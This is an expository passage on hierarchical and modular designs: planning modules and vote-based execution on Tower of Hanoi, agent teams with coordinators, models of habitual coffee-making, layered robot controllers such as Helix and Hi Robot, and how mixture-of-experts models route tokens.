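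Suppose a large, a medium and a small disk are stacked on peg A and must be moved to peg C. The TaskDecomposer sets the intermediate goal of moving the medium and small disks to peg B, which would free the large one. If the Actor first proposes moving the medium disk, the Monitor checks the rules, finds that the small disk is on top of it, and sends back the reason for rejecting the move. The Actor then proposes moving the small disk to B or C, both of which are legal.

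The Predictor writes out the position after each move, and the planner repeats the process to look one move further ahead. If the small disk goes to C and the medium disk to B, one more move reaches the intermediate goal. If the small disk goes to B and the medium disk to C, reaching it takes three more. The Evaluator should therefore favour moving the small disk to C. After the planner chooses a move, the Orchestrator compares the new position with the intermediate goal, and the cycle starts again if they differ.

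The Evaluator is a weak point, as this example shows. It uses a scoring rule that GPT-4 suggested. The rule adds up how far each disk is from its proper height in the stack and includes a penalty for every disk on the wrong peg. In both positions, one disk is on the wrong peg and the small disk is one place too low. If the Evaluator applies the rule exactly, both positions get the same score, and the planner chooses between them at random.

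### What the modules contributed

Mondal and colleagues disguised the puzzle as lists of numbers so GPT-4 couldn't rely on solutions from its training data. They tested 24 starting positions with three disks and 80 with four, and counted a problem as solved only if the solver made no illegal moves. The worked examples all had three disks.

| Method | Solved, three disks | Solved, four disks | Illegal moves, three disks |
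|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 11% | 2% | 30% |
| GPT-4 with two worked examples | 46% | 1% | 12% |
| GPT-4 with chain of thought | 42% | 5% | 22% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 25% | 1% | 24% |
| Tree search with GPT-4 | 6% | 0% | 14% |
| MAP | 74% | 24% | 0% |

Like MAP, debate used several copies of the model, but they all had the same job, and it did worse than one copy given two worked examples. Tree search also explored several lines of play, but it combined proposing a move with predicting its result and had no separate module for setting subgoals. MAP's lead therefore evidently doesn't come from extra copies or extra search alone.

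Some of MAP's advantage might have come from the TaskDecomposer's prompt, which explains the recursive strategy. Mondal and colleagues therefore gave the simpler methods the same explanation. Chain of thought rose to 50% and GPT-4 alone to 23%, both still well below MAP's 74%.

The researchers also removed modules one at a time. Without the TaskDecomposer, MAP solved 50% of the three-disk problems. Without tree search, it solved 32%. Without the Monitor, it solved 27%, and illegal moves rose from none to 31%. The Monitor is a higher module in the full sense, because it takes the Actor's proposal as input and its feedback changes what the Actor does next. Removing it therefore directly tested whether a regulating module helps, and it clearly did.

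It is less clear how much this supports the general case for higher modules. Removing the search did almost as much damage, and with only 24 problems the difference between 32% and 27% is about one puzzle. One illegal move fails the whole attempt, so a part that blocks illegal moves is bound to matter under this scoring. A few lines of ordinary code could check the two rules perfectly. The Monitor and the Actor are also the same network, so the experiment supports giving monitoring a separate step with its own instructions, but not a separate network. Nelson and Narens's definition allows this arrangement.

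MAP's Monitor checks whether a move is legal but doesn't track whether the plan is making progress, and MAP's failures suggest that it needed to. In one run, MAP failed on six of the 24 problems. The Monitor, Predictor and Orchestrator made no mistakes, but in all six cases the planner made moves that brought it no closer to its goal, and in five it returned to a position it had already visited. Minsky proposed his B-brain to catch this kind of repetition.

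The approach carried over to other tasks. In a disguised block-stacking problem, MAP solved 27.4% of cases, compared with 10.6% for chain of thought. Mondal and colleagues had left out tree search and the TaskDecomposer for this problem, so the gain probably came from proposing, checking and tracking one move at a time. However, MAP used a lot of computation. A three-disk puzzle took about 43 calls to GPT-4 and 50,000 input tokens, and a single copy of GPT-4 was not allowed the same amount of computation in any of the comparisons.

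### A million moves without an error

MAP still failed on most four-disk puzzles. In 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues found that newer reasoning models could solve puzzles with five or six disks but almost never solved larger ones, even when their instructions included the algorithm. Even a low error rate makes long solutions unlikely to succeed. A solver with a 99% chance of getting each move right has a 37% chance of completing 100 moves without a mistake and practically no chance of completing a million.

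Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle by using separate model calls for each move. Each call gave a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. Ordinary software made several calls for each move, counted the answers as votes, and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every other.

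Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that there is only one wrong answer to vote for. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>)

and the chance of a perfect solution is this number raised to the power of the number of moves. With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, about one decision in 970,000 goes wrong. Since 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves, the system should make about one error per attempt, and it has a 34% chance of making none. A lead of four reduces the error rate to one in 96 million and raises the chance of a perfect solution to 99%. The improvement costs only about one extra vote per move.

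GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error per thousand moves, fewer than this example assumes, so a lead of three votes was enough. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most moves needed only three votes, though one took 18 rounds. Without voting, the same error rate would have produced about a thousand mistakes.

Splitting the task into single moves also kept the cost of voting low. If each call supplied many moves, far fewer answers would be entirely correct. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, at 99% accuracy per move, ten moves per call would raise the cost by about 9%, and a thousand would multiply it by about 23,000. With single moves, an interruption or error destroys only a little work, as with Simon's watchmaker.

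The calculation depends heavily on errors being independent. If the model is prone to error on a particular position, its votes will tend to be wrong together, and more votes may not help. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, because they had noticed that both problems often accompanied muddled reasoning. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

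The filter is a simple form of monitoring and control. Unlike MAP's Monitor, it detects signs that the reasoning is going badly, and it responds by asking again. It consists of a length limit and a format check, and neither uses any knowledge of the puzzle. Even regulation this crude can evidently be useful when the task is split into small pieces.

Voting also can't repair a mistake that has won the vote, because the next call continues from the wrong position. *LEAD* (2026), which also uses step-by-step decomposition on Tower of Hanoi, identifies this lack of recovery as a bottleneck in long tasks. A higher module that detected the error and went back would help, though the million-move run never needed one.

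### Who supplied the plan?

An obvious objection is that people had already done the planning. They decided that one step meant one move, and they included the strategy in every call. With an even number of disks, a solver can alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it, without ever looking ahead. Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that real work rarely comes already divided into steps. Their objection is fair, but their own system, an elaborate alternative, was tested on the same puzzle, so it does little to settle the question.

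Meyerson and colleagues accept the limitation. They wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan reliably, separately from whether they can find one, and they point out that the models usually suggest the same strategy when nobody provides it. Their result therefore shows what decomposition and voting can do for execution, but not how a system could discover the right decomposition for an unfamiliar problem.

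One trained network can do part of that job. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch to manage a stack of instructions, of which it can read only the top one. When the top instruction is to move five disks from A to C, the network replaces it with three: move four disks to B, move the fifth disk to C, and move the four disks from B to C. When the instruction is to move a single disk, the network outputs the move. It solved every puzzle from 1 to 20 disks, although 15% of the different instructions had been missing from its training.

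The same network sets the subgoals and issues the moves, and nothing checks the moves, so this division of labour requires neither separate modules nor a monitor. But the training examples contained the recursive algorithm already broken into steps, and the stack is ordinary software outside the network. For 20 disks there are at most 120 different instructions like "move this many disks from here to there", and the solution uses them more than a million times in total. The network learned to apply a procedure that people had designed, much as Lake and Baroni's transformer learned from grammars whose structure they had chosen.

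An earlier version shows how much the outside stack helped. There, the network could read any note but had to calculate the number of the next one. It averaged 92% on puzzles of up to 15 disks when 5% of the instructions were missing from training, and 41% when half were missing. Most failures were arithmetic errors in keeping track of the notes. When Futuhi and Sturtevant handled the arithmetic separately, the failures disappeared.

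### Reasoning models without help

Another reply is that better models will need less of this scaffolding, but there is little evidence on this from Tower of Hanoi. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on this puzzle and eight others, and still finds limits as the problems grow. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, but few scores for them have been published, so it is unclear how many disks the best models of late 2026 can manage unaided.

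Past a certain number of disks, the full list of moves is too long for a model to write out, however well it reasons. GPT-5 Pro can handle 400,000 tokens at once. If each written move takes ten tokens, a 15-disk solution just fits and a 16-disk solution does not. This limit can't explain failures at seven or eight disks, which take only 127 or 255 moves. A model that can run code can avoid writing out the moves itself by using a program of about ten lines that prints the solution for any number of disks.

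Smaller current models still struggle with long procedures. Futuhi and Sturtevant trained another small network to search mazes with the help of a stack, and compared it with Qwen3.5-9B, a general model 778 times as large. The small network failed on one of 450 searches. Qwen3.5-9B completed none, with or without the stack or extended reasoning. The small network had an advantage because it had trained on mazes of the same kind, but the comparison still shows that general ability and extra reasoning don't guarantee reliable execution.

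### Teams under a coordinator

Companies now apply the same idea on a larger scale with teams of agents. An agent is a language model that can use tools and act repeatedly on the results. In many teams, one agent serves as a higher module by dividing the work, reading the other agents' reports and telling them what to do next.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether such a coordinator helps. They used nine models from three companies and gave teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and computing budget. Some teams had a coordinator, and in others the agents debated as equals. The table gives average success rates on five of their six sets of tasks.

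| Task | One agent | Team with coordinator | Team of equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

The coordinated teams' 81% relative improvement in financial analysis is only limited evidence for a higher module, because the team of equals did nearly as well. Agents that worked without any contact, and whose answers the system simply joined together, improved by 57%. Most of the benefit came from letting several agents research different parts of a question rather than from putting one of them in charge.

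Teams did badly at crafting because each step depends on the one before. A single agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and makes the item. The coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages. Across all six sets of tasks and all types of team, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%.

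Tower of Hanoi is also a sequence of dependent steps, yet Meyerson and colleagues divided it among millions of calls. The difference is probably in the information that has to pass from one call or agent to the next. A list of disks on three pegs contains everything the next call needs, whereas agents on a messier task have to compress a long history into a short message. Meyerson and colleagues could also use as many votes as they needed, while Kim and colleagues held the budget fixed.

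Coordinators did seem to limit errors. On a measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures, independent agents scored 17.2 and coordinated teams 4.4, compared with 1 for a single agent. But the teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's, and the measure didn't predict success once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams.

Their results support the view that stronger models need less scaffolding. Once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tended to make performance worse. The threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained about 37% of the variation in results it hadn't been fitted to. Team size also affected token use in web development, where *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of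 about eight and more in larger teams.

Anthropic has nevertheless succeeded with a much larger team of agents. The team's first project, in August and September 2026, was to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. They completed the proof after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that splits each statement into smaller ones and records which are ready to prove. Anthropic reports that the work used about six billion output tokens. According to its technical report, people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

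*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a second run, without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct it. One lead agent and 999 helpers had general programming tools and a shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes. Under their instructions, the lead was to divide the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were to expect work from it. The team finished in 28.7 hours with a third as many output tokens, and its proof was a seventh as long.

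The second team had a considerable head start because it received 60 statements to prove, which outlined the proof, along with the necessary definitions and 47 results from the first proof. It also used a newer model. Even so, the designers had replaced a specialised platform with a database and a simple chain of command, as one would expect if better models need less built-in structure.

They did keep the chain of command, and there is reason to think it mattered. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and results, but struggle as long-lived equals without a clear hierarchy. However, Martin and colleagues describe no comparable run without a lead. Lean and the surrounding software also provided some of the regulation. Lean rejected faulty proofs,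 and the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to continue.

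## Kitchen tasks: hierarchy in models of human action and in robots

Making a cup of coffee takes far less planning than Tower of Hanoi, but psychologists have argued for years about what kind of system produces it. The task divides into subtasks, such as adding sugar, some of which also occur in other tasks, such as making tea. One camp infers that the mind has a separate unit for each subtask, with higher units directing lower ones. The other thinks that a single network can learn the whole routine. Builders of household robots now face much the same choice as an engineering decision.

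### A hierarchy of schemas

In 1951 the psychologist Karl Lashley pointed out that a chain of habits, in which each action triggers the next, cannot explain this kind of behaviour. Someone who has just picked up a spoon may next stir the coffee or scoop sugar. Picking up the spoon doesn't determine which of these comes next, so the person must also keep track of the wider task.

Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice built a hierarchical computer model of coffee-making in 2000. Its lowest units stand for simple actions such as picking something up, and its higher units, called schemas, stand for subtasks and the whole task. An active schema activates the units below it, while units at the same level inhibit one another. Goal nodes between the levels hold back activation until the earlier steps are complete. The model left out steps when Cooper and Shallice weakened the influence of higher units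 on lower ones, and it repeated steps when they weakened the competition between units.

In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, Botvinick and Plaut (2004) objected that Cooper and Shallice had put the hierarchy into their model by hand, so the model didn't explain how anybody acquires one. They also objected that the model stipulated that a higher unit stays active until its subgoals are achieved. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the model includes control but assumes much of the monitoring.

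Another objection concerns routines that vary with context. A waiter might have three regular customers: one takes no sugar, one takes one spoonful and one takes two. A model with a single unit for adding sugar can't easily vary the amount, while a model with a separate unit for each customer doesn't capture how much the versions have in common.

### One network that makes coffee

Botvinick and Plaut's alternative was a recurrent network with 50 hidden units, the units between input and output. At each step it receives the features of the object it is looking at and of the object it is holding, and selects one of 19 actions. Some actions change the scene, such as "pour", and others move its gaze, such as "fixate-spoon". The hidden units also receive their own values from the previous step:

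h<sub>t</sub> = σ(Wx<sub>t</sub> + Uh<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here x is the input, h is the list of 50 hidden values, and W and U are tables of learned weights. The function σ maps each result into the range from 0 to 1. Anything the network retains about the task has to be in h.

The training set contained four versions of coffee-making, which differed in whether sugar or cream came first and whether the sugar came from a packet or a bowl. One version took 37 steps. The set also contained two versions of tea-making and 267 single-step examples of what a person could plausibly do with the objects in view. At every step of a sequence, the training program compared the network's choice with the correct action and adjusted the weights.

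Botvinick and Plaut then let the trained network act in a simulated kitchen, where each action changed its next input. It completed 300 test runs without an error. In 100 of them it received no instruction about which drink to make, and it made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times. In the other 200, the instruction appeared only at the first step, so the network had to retain it.

The hidden values show how it did so. Adding sugar from a packet involves the same objects and actions in both drinks, and the hidden values followed almost the same course in each. But a slight shift between the two courses, which Botvinick and Plaut call "shading", preserved the information about which drink the network was making. When they retrained the network on the waiter's three orders, it learned all of them without errors, using very similar hidden values for the steps that the orders shared.

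The recurrent network performs this hierarchical task without separate levels or a higher module. A single pool of units holds information about the current step, the subtask and the whole job at the same time.

### Slips of action

To imitate distraction, Botvinick and Plaut added random noise to the hidden values after each step. With a little noise, most errors came between subtasks and usually consisted of a whole subtask in the wrong place. The network added sugar twice, skipped the sugar, or put cream in tea, though the tea sequences it had learned contained no cream. Volunteers who kept diaries for the psychologist James Reason reported making the same kinds of slip. With heavy noise, the network's behaviour became disorganized in ways that resemble the errors of some patients with brain damage.

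People also tend to lapse from a rarer task into a more common one, and so did the network. The odds that it put cream in tea were 0.02 when tea was five times as common as coffee in training, 0.07 when the two were equally common, and 0.15 when coffee was five times as common as tea.

The model also led to an untested prediction. When the network is halfway through adding cream, its next step doesn't depend on whether it has already added sugar, and its patterns for the two situations become more alike. They separate again towards the end of the subtask, when that information determines what comes next. Noise in the middle is therefore more likely to turn one pattern into the other, although the mistake shows only when the subtask ends. If people work the same way, interrupting them in the middle of a subtask should cause more slips than interrupting them near its end. Botvinick and Bylsma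 confirmed this in 2005 by repeatedly interrupting people who were making coffee.

This is better evidence of human-like error than Lake and Baroni's, because Lake and Baroni included people's mistakes in their network's training, while Botvinick and Plaut trained theirs only on correct sequences. Botvinick and Plaut did choose where to add the noise and how much, and their network's everyday slips resemble people's mainly in kind rather than in exact frequency. Still, one small network and one type of disturbance produced omissions, repetitions and intrusions from another task. Cooper and Shallice needed different kinds of damage to produce different errors, and without special additions their model never repeated a whole subtask after doing something else in between.

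### What each side conceded

Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, responded with new simulations and a list of problems with the recurrent network. They concluded that an adequate theory needs explicit schemas and goals that cause behaviour, because people are more flexible than a learned sequence allows. Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, called the critique careful and constructive but thought Cooper and Shallice had mistaken details of one program for matters of theory and underestimated what recurrent networks can do.

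Botvinick and Plaut also conceded that two interacting systems control human action, one for habits and one for pursuing goals, and they presented their network as a model of the habit system only. Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal (2013) quote this concession in *The Goal Circuit Model*. A person who finds the sugar bowl empty has to depart from the routine, and the 2004 model was never meant to explain how. Botvinick had helped to propose the theory that the anterior cingulate detects conflict, so he was not opposed to regulation in general.

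Cooper and Shallice conceded less at the time. Their last reply was titled *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed*. They could accept that routine action runs without supervision, because Shallice and Donald Norman had proposed this in 1986. Cooper and colleagues compare that theory to a horse and rider. The rider can choose the path at a fork but doesn't know which leg the horse should move next, and on a familiar road the horse gets home without help. The dispute in 2006 was about whether the system for routine action, the horse in this comparison, needs a hierarchy of its own.

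Cooper later moved much closer to his opponents' position on that point. The model he built with Ruh and Mareschal uses an extended version of Botvinick and Plaut's recurrent network as the routine system. The network takes the current goals as an extra input and predicts the next goals as well as the next action. An executive system can steer it by setting the goals, but as the network learns to predict them, it needs less steering. Cooper and colleagues report that the model keeps important features of the original's behaviour while tolerating noise and taking instructions. It can also cope with small changes, such as a packet that is already open.

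A single network can therefore account for much of routine behaviour, including its errors. Both sides of the coffee dispute accepted a second system for behaviour outside the routine, but the 2013 model mainly specifies how that system could influence the first and leaves open how it would determine what to do.

### Helix: a slow network and a fast one

Speed gives robot builders a reason to use two levels that hardly arises in a simulation of coffee-making. A network that can interpret kitchen scenes and spoken requests is large and therefore slow to run, but a robot hand holding a wet glass needs corrections much sooner than such a network can produce them.

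*Helix* (2025), from the robot company Figure, describes a system that controls the upper body of a humanoid robot. Its larger part, System 2, has 7 billion parameters and began as a model trained on images and text from the internet. It interprets the scene and the request seven to nine times a second and summarises the result in a single list of numbers. The smaller part, System 1, has 80 million parameters. It receives the latest list and camera images, and sends commands to the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second, or about 22 to 29 times for each update from System 2.

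Figure named its robot's two systems after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). When someone asked the robot to pick up "the desert item", it had to work out that this meant a toy cactus, choose the nearer hand and grasp the toy. Interpreting the phrase takes general knowledge, which System 2 is good at applying, while the grasp needs fast corrections from System 1.

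Figure trained the two networks together on about 500 hours of people operating robots by remote control. Errors in the robot's movements led to adjustments in both networks, so training determined what the numbers passed between them meant. During training, Figure gave the small network slightly outdated messages from the large one, to match the delay on a real robot. Helix combines the two approaches in this dispute, because people fixed the division of labour but the whole system learned as one network.

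System 2 directs System 1 but gets only limited information back. Its input includes the scene and the position of the wrists and fingers, which is enough to detect that a cup is still on the table. It receives nothing about System 1's processing, such as the network's uncertainty about its grip. Helix's estimate of how much of the task is complete comes from System 1, along with the movement commands. System 2 therefore does much less than LeCun's configurator, which would also adjust how the other modules work.

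In 2026 Figure extended the design to the legs (*Introducing Helix 02*). System 1 now uses touch sensors and cameras in the palms, and sets targets for every joint in the body. Below it, Figure added System 0, a network of 10 million parameters that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. System 0 learned in simulation to follow more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Sutton would presumably approve of replacing hand-written code with a learned network, but Figure did so by adding another level to a hierarchy that people had designed.

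Figure's main demonstration is a four-minute video in which a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher. It carries out 61 actions without human help, and closes a drawer with its hip when its hands are full. Figure gives no success rate, and neither of its two reports compares the layered design with a single large network, so the videos show that the design can work but not how much the layers contribute. The company's product page describes Helix as "designed to reason like a human", but the published evidence concerns its ability at chores and movement learned from human recordings. It doesn't test whether the system reasons or makes mistakes as people do.

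### Hi Robot: separate models for commands and movements

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has tested more directly whether a higher level helps. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) uses two models built from the same 3-billion-parameter vision-language model. The high-level model takes the user's request and images of the scene as input and outputs a short command, such as "pick up one slice of bread". The low-level model, π0, turns that command into movements. The high-level model generates a new command every second, or immediately if the user speaks.

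Recordings of robots rarely include people changing their minds, so Shi and colleagues had to create that part of the training data. They cut the recordings into short skills, mostly one to three seconds long, and labelled each one. They then gave the scene and the label to another AI model, which generated something a user might have said beforehand. For a robot picking up lettuce, the output might be "Can you add some lettuce for me?"

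The tests covered clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. People made requests, such as asking the robot to clear away only the rubbish, and interrupted with remarks like "that's not trash". An evaluator who didn't know which method was running scored how well the robot followed instructions and how many objects ended up in the right place.

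The most informative comparison was with a single-level version of π0 trained on the same invented requests. Hi Robot did better on both measures. The single-level version often went back to clearing everything off the table and had trouble with corrections made partway through. The extra data therefore can't explain the whole advantage. But Hi Robot also had a second 3-billion-parameter model and an extra step of putting the next action into words, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

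The high-level model also had to match its commands to what the low-level model could do. Shi and colleagues tried replacing it with OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, which they gave a list of suitable commands. Hi Robot's own high-level model still scored over 40% higher on average for following instructions. GPT-4o misidentified objects, directed the robot to pick up more while its gripper was full, and once issued the command "pick up bermuda triangle". When an expert human gave the commands, the same low-level model performed almost perfectly. These results fit the premise that a regulator needs a model of what it regulates, which Hi Robot's high-level model gained from training on the robot's own data.

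Hi Robot's monitoring is as limited as Helix's. The high-level model receives camera images showing the result of a command, but no direct signal of whether the lower model has succeeded. Shi and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that future systems give the high-level model more information about how well each command went. They also write that having two separate models is "not fundamental" to the design. One model could play both roles, which would be separate only in how the model is run.

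### π0.5: one model that names the subtask first

A few months later, Physical Intelligence built such a model, π0.5. Given images of a messy kitchen, it generates a subtask such as "pick up the plate", then uses that text to generate the next second of movement. The same main network does both, with a smaller set of additional weights that helps generate the movements. This is much like a chain of thought, because the written subtask guides the rest of the computation.

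The company tested π0.5 in homes that had not appeared in its training data, and varied the high-level step separately from the training. Three of the versions matter most here:

| Version | Learned from subtask labels | Wrote a subtask before acting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Yes | Yes | Best |
| Step skipped when acting | Yes | No | Close behind |
| No high-level training or step | No | No | Clearly worse |

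Surprisingly, the version in the middle row kept a large part of the benefit, even though it went straight from the request to the movements without naming the subtask, as it had learned to do. Learning to predict subtasks evidently improved the network's choice of movements even when it didn't name them. ARC Prize found something similar in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, where training with repeated refinement improved even the first answer.

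In two further versions, GPT-4 or an expert human chose the subtasks instead of π0.5. The robot did worst of all with GPT-4, and slightly worse with the human than when the full model chose its own subtasks. So even a very capable separate adviser brought no advantage once the network had learned to pick subtasks for its own body.

"Hierarchy" can mean choosing a subtask before working out the movements, or dividing a system into separate modules. In these results, the first helped π0.5 somewhat and the second wasn't necessary. Neither Physical Intelligence paper shows that separate modules would be worse, because neither compares one shared network with two specialised networks of the same total size and training. The π0.5 tests also didn't isolate monitoring, since the model uses the same camera images to track progress and to act.

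### How good a reason is speed?

A falling cup shows why a fast lower level is useful. If a network samples the scene eight times a second, a cup that slips just after one sample falls nearly eight centimetres before the next. At 200 samples a second, it falls about a tenth of a millimetre. A network of 7 billion parameters cannot run 200 times a second on the low-power processors that a Figure robot carries.

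But a large network can control motors without running once per command. π0, which has about 3 billion parameters, produces a series of movements in each run, and the robot carries them out before or during the next run. This works well for clearing a table, where little changes within half a second, but badly for sudden events such as a cup falling, since the cup drops more than a metre in that time. Speed is therefore a much stronger reason for a separate fast network when a robot has to react quickly to touch, changes in balance or another moving body than when it can safely commit to its next few movements.

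Faster hardware would ease the limit, but designers would still have to choose between running a network more often and making it larger. A processor 25 times as fast could run Helix's large network 200 times a second, but Figure might prefer to use the extra speed for a larger, more capable network. A layered robot is organised a little like the human nervous system, probably because more complex processing takes longer in both. The spinal cord begins to correct an unexpected tug on the arm within about 50 milliseconds, while responding to something seen takes roughly 200.

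In Zhang and colleagues' maze experiments, planning in stages would have helped on a processor of any speed, so speed was not the reason for hierarchy there. π0.5 suggests that one network can get some of the advantage of planning in stages by naming a subtask before it acts.

Speed explains why a robot might need a small, quick part below a large, slow one, but not why the slow part should act as a *higher* module that tracks how the quick part is working and changes its methods when they fail. In the puzzle solvers, where researchers could choose the two speeds freely, fast and slow states were useful without this oversight. In Helix, the physical world imposes the difference in speed, and the lower networks, which detect the error first, make most of the corrections.

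## MiCRo: a language model divided into brain-like experts

Figure divided its robot's control system by speed, while a team at EPFL, a Swiss university, has divided a language model by subject, following the way neuroscientists divide the human brain. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata et al., 2025) describes the model, MiCRo, which has four parts in every layer, one each for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. The paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and EPFL's headline announced a model that "thinks like we do".

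MiCRo adapts the mixture of experts, a design that many large language models already use. An expert is one of several parallel sub-networks in a layer, and a router selects which of them process each token. Developers do not normally assign each expert a specialty.

### How a router chooses

Each layer of a transformer has two stages. The first, attention, brings in information from other tokens. The second, a feed-forward network, then works on each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that one feed-forward network with several, and runs only a few of them for any given token. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give the standard equations:

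h = W<sub>r</sub>x

g<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>h<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>h<sub>j</sub></sup>

y = Σ g<sub>i</sub>E<sub>i</sub>(x), summed over the k experts with the highest g<sub>i</sub>

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, and W<sub>r</sub> is a table of learned weights. Multiplying them gives each expert a score, h<sub>i</sub>. The second line turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The layer's output, y, is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by its share.

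Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The shares are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer runs the first two experts, adds 0.64 of one output to 0.24 of the other, and skips the remaining two. (Some models rescale the chosen shares so that they add up to 1 again.)

Companies use this design mainly because it lets them add parameters to a model with little extra computation. Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them per token. Those totals imply that every token uses the same 1.7 billion or so parameters, and that each of the eight experts has about 5.7 billion across all layers. Mixtral therefore needs about as much computation as an ordinary model of 13 billion parameters,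 while its capacity to store knowledge is closer to that of a much larger one. The computer still has to keep all 47 billion parameters in memory.

Later models have many more experts. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 128 per layer in Qwen3, 256 in DeepSeek-V3 and 384 in Kimi-K2. It also cites OLMoE, an open model that uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token and can outperform ordinary models trained with six or seven times as much computing. The mixture of experts belongs mostly to the scaling side of the dispute, because its designers divided the network so that it could have more parameters without using them all for each token, and they let training determine what each expert does.

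### What ordinary experts specialise in

Without a constraint, a router tends to send nearly all its input to a few experts, similar to the collapse of modules in Mittal and colleagues' small networks. Developers usually counter this by adding a penalty for uneven use during training. The penalty spreads the input across all the experts, but it doesn't make any of them specialize in a particular subject.

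Researchers disagree about what the experts learn. For each expert, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, collected the 20 passages in which it had the largest effect on the model's calculations, and had another language model describe the expert's job in one sentence. A second model was usually good at using this description to pick out new passages that activated the expert. The jobs were mostly narrow. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, and another completes chemical names that end in "-ine" or "-ase". An expert in Qwen3 responds to the provinces and districts of Iran. A few experts had broader subjects, such as patents and legal documents.

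Lasy and colleagues found that experts were much less unified. For each expert, they took the 20 fine-grained features of the text that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted them into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had one subject, its features should all fall into one group. They fell into 10.8 groups on average in OLMoE and 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, while a random assignment would give about 16.6. An expert's features are thus somewhat related but still cover many unrelated topics. Lasy and colleagues think this may be efficient, because two jobs that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other.

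Both studies examined OLMoE, so the difference probably comes from their methods. The passages where an expert has its largest effect are likely to show its most obvious function but not its others.

Some experts specialise in ways people would recognise. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly two models' routers favoured each expert for Hebrew and for English. In a Nemotron model, the router favoured 18 of 128 experts for Hebrew and 16 for English, with no clear difference for the other 94. In a Qwen model, more than half of the experts were favoured for one language or the other.

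Division by academic subject is harder to find. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, tested three models on MMLU questions sorted into nine fields, such as physics and law. In the layers they describe in detail, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received 30% to 70% of the router's total weight, whatever the field. When they blocked the committee in a single layer of one model, accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, but they didn't block an equal number of other experts for comparison. By default, they recorded routing only at the last token of each question. In a multiple-choice test, that token may well be the same in every field, which would make routing look more similar across fields than it is.

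Wang, Xu and colleagues describe the committee as a control layer that coordinates the model's logic and grammar. Their evidence is that words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" reliably activate its members. This suggests that the members are experts in common words and sentence structure, but it doesn't show that they receive information about the other experts' work or change how the others do it.

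Most of these findings fit the conclusion of *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) that routing shouldn't be expected to match human categories unless training includes an explicit reason for it to. The reason can be quite indirect. *EMO* (2026) required all the tokens in a document to share a limited pool of experts. Groups of experts then came to match subject areas, although nobody had labelled any text by subject, and the full model performed as well as a standard one.

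### Four experts and their brain networks

AlKhamissi and colleagues used a more direct method and chose the subjects themselves. Each of MiCRo's experts stands for a network of brain regions.

| Expert | Brain network | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Language network | Processes spoken and written language, but not mathematics or music |
| Logic | Multiple-demand network | Becomes more active as a problem gets harder |
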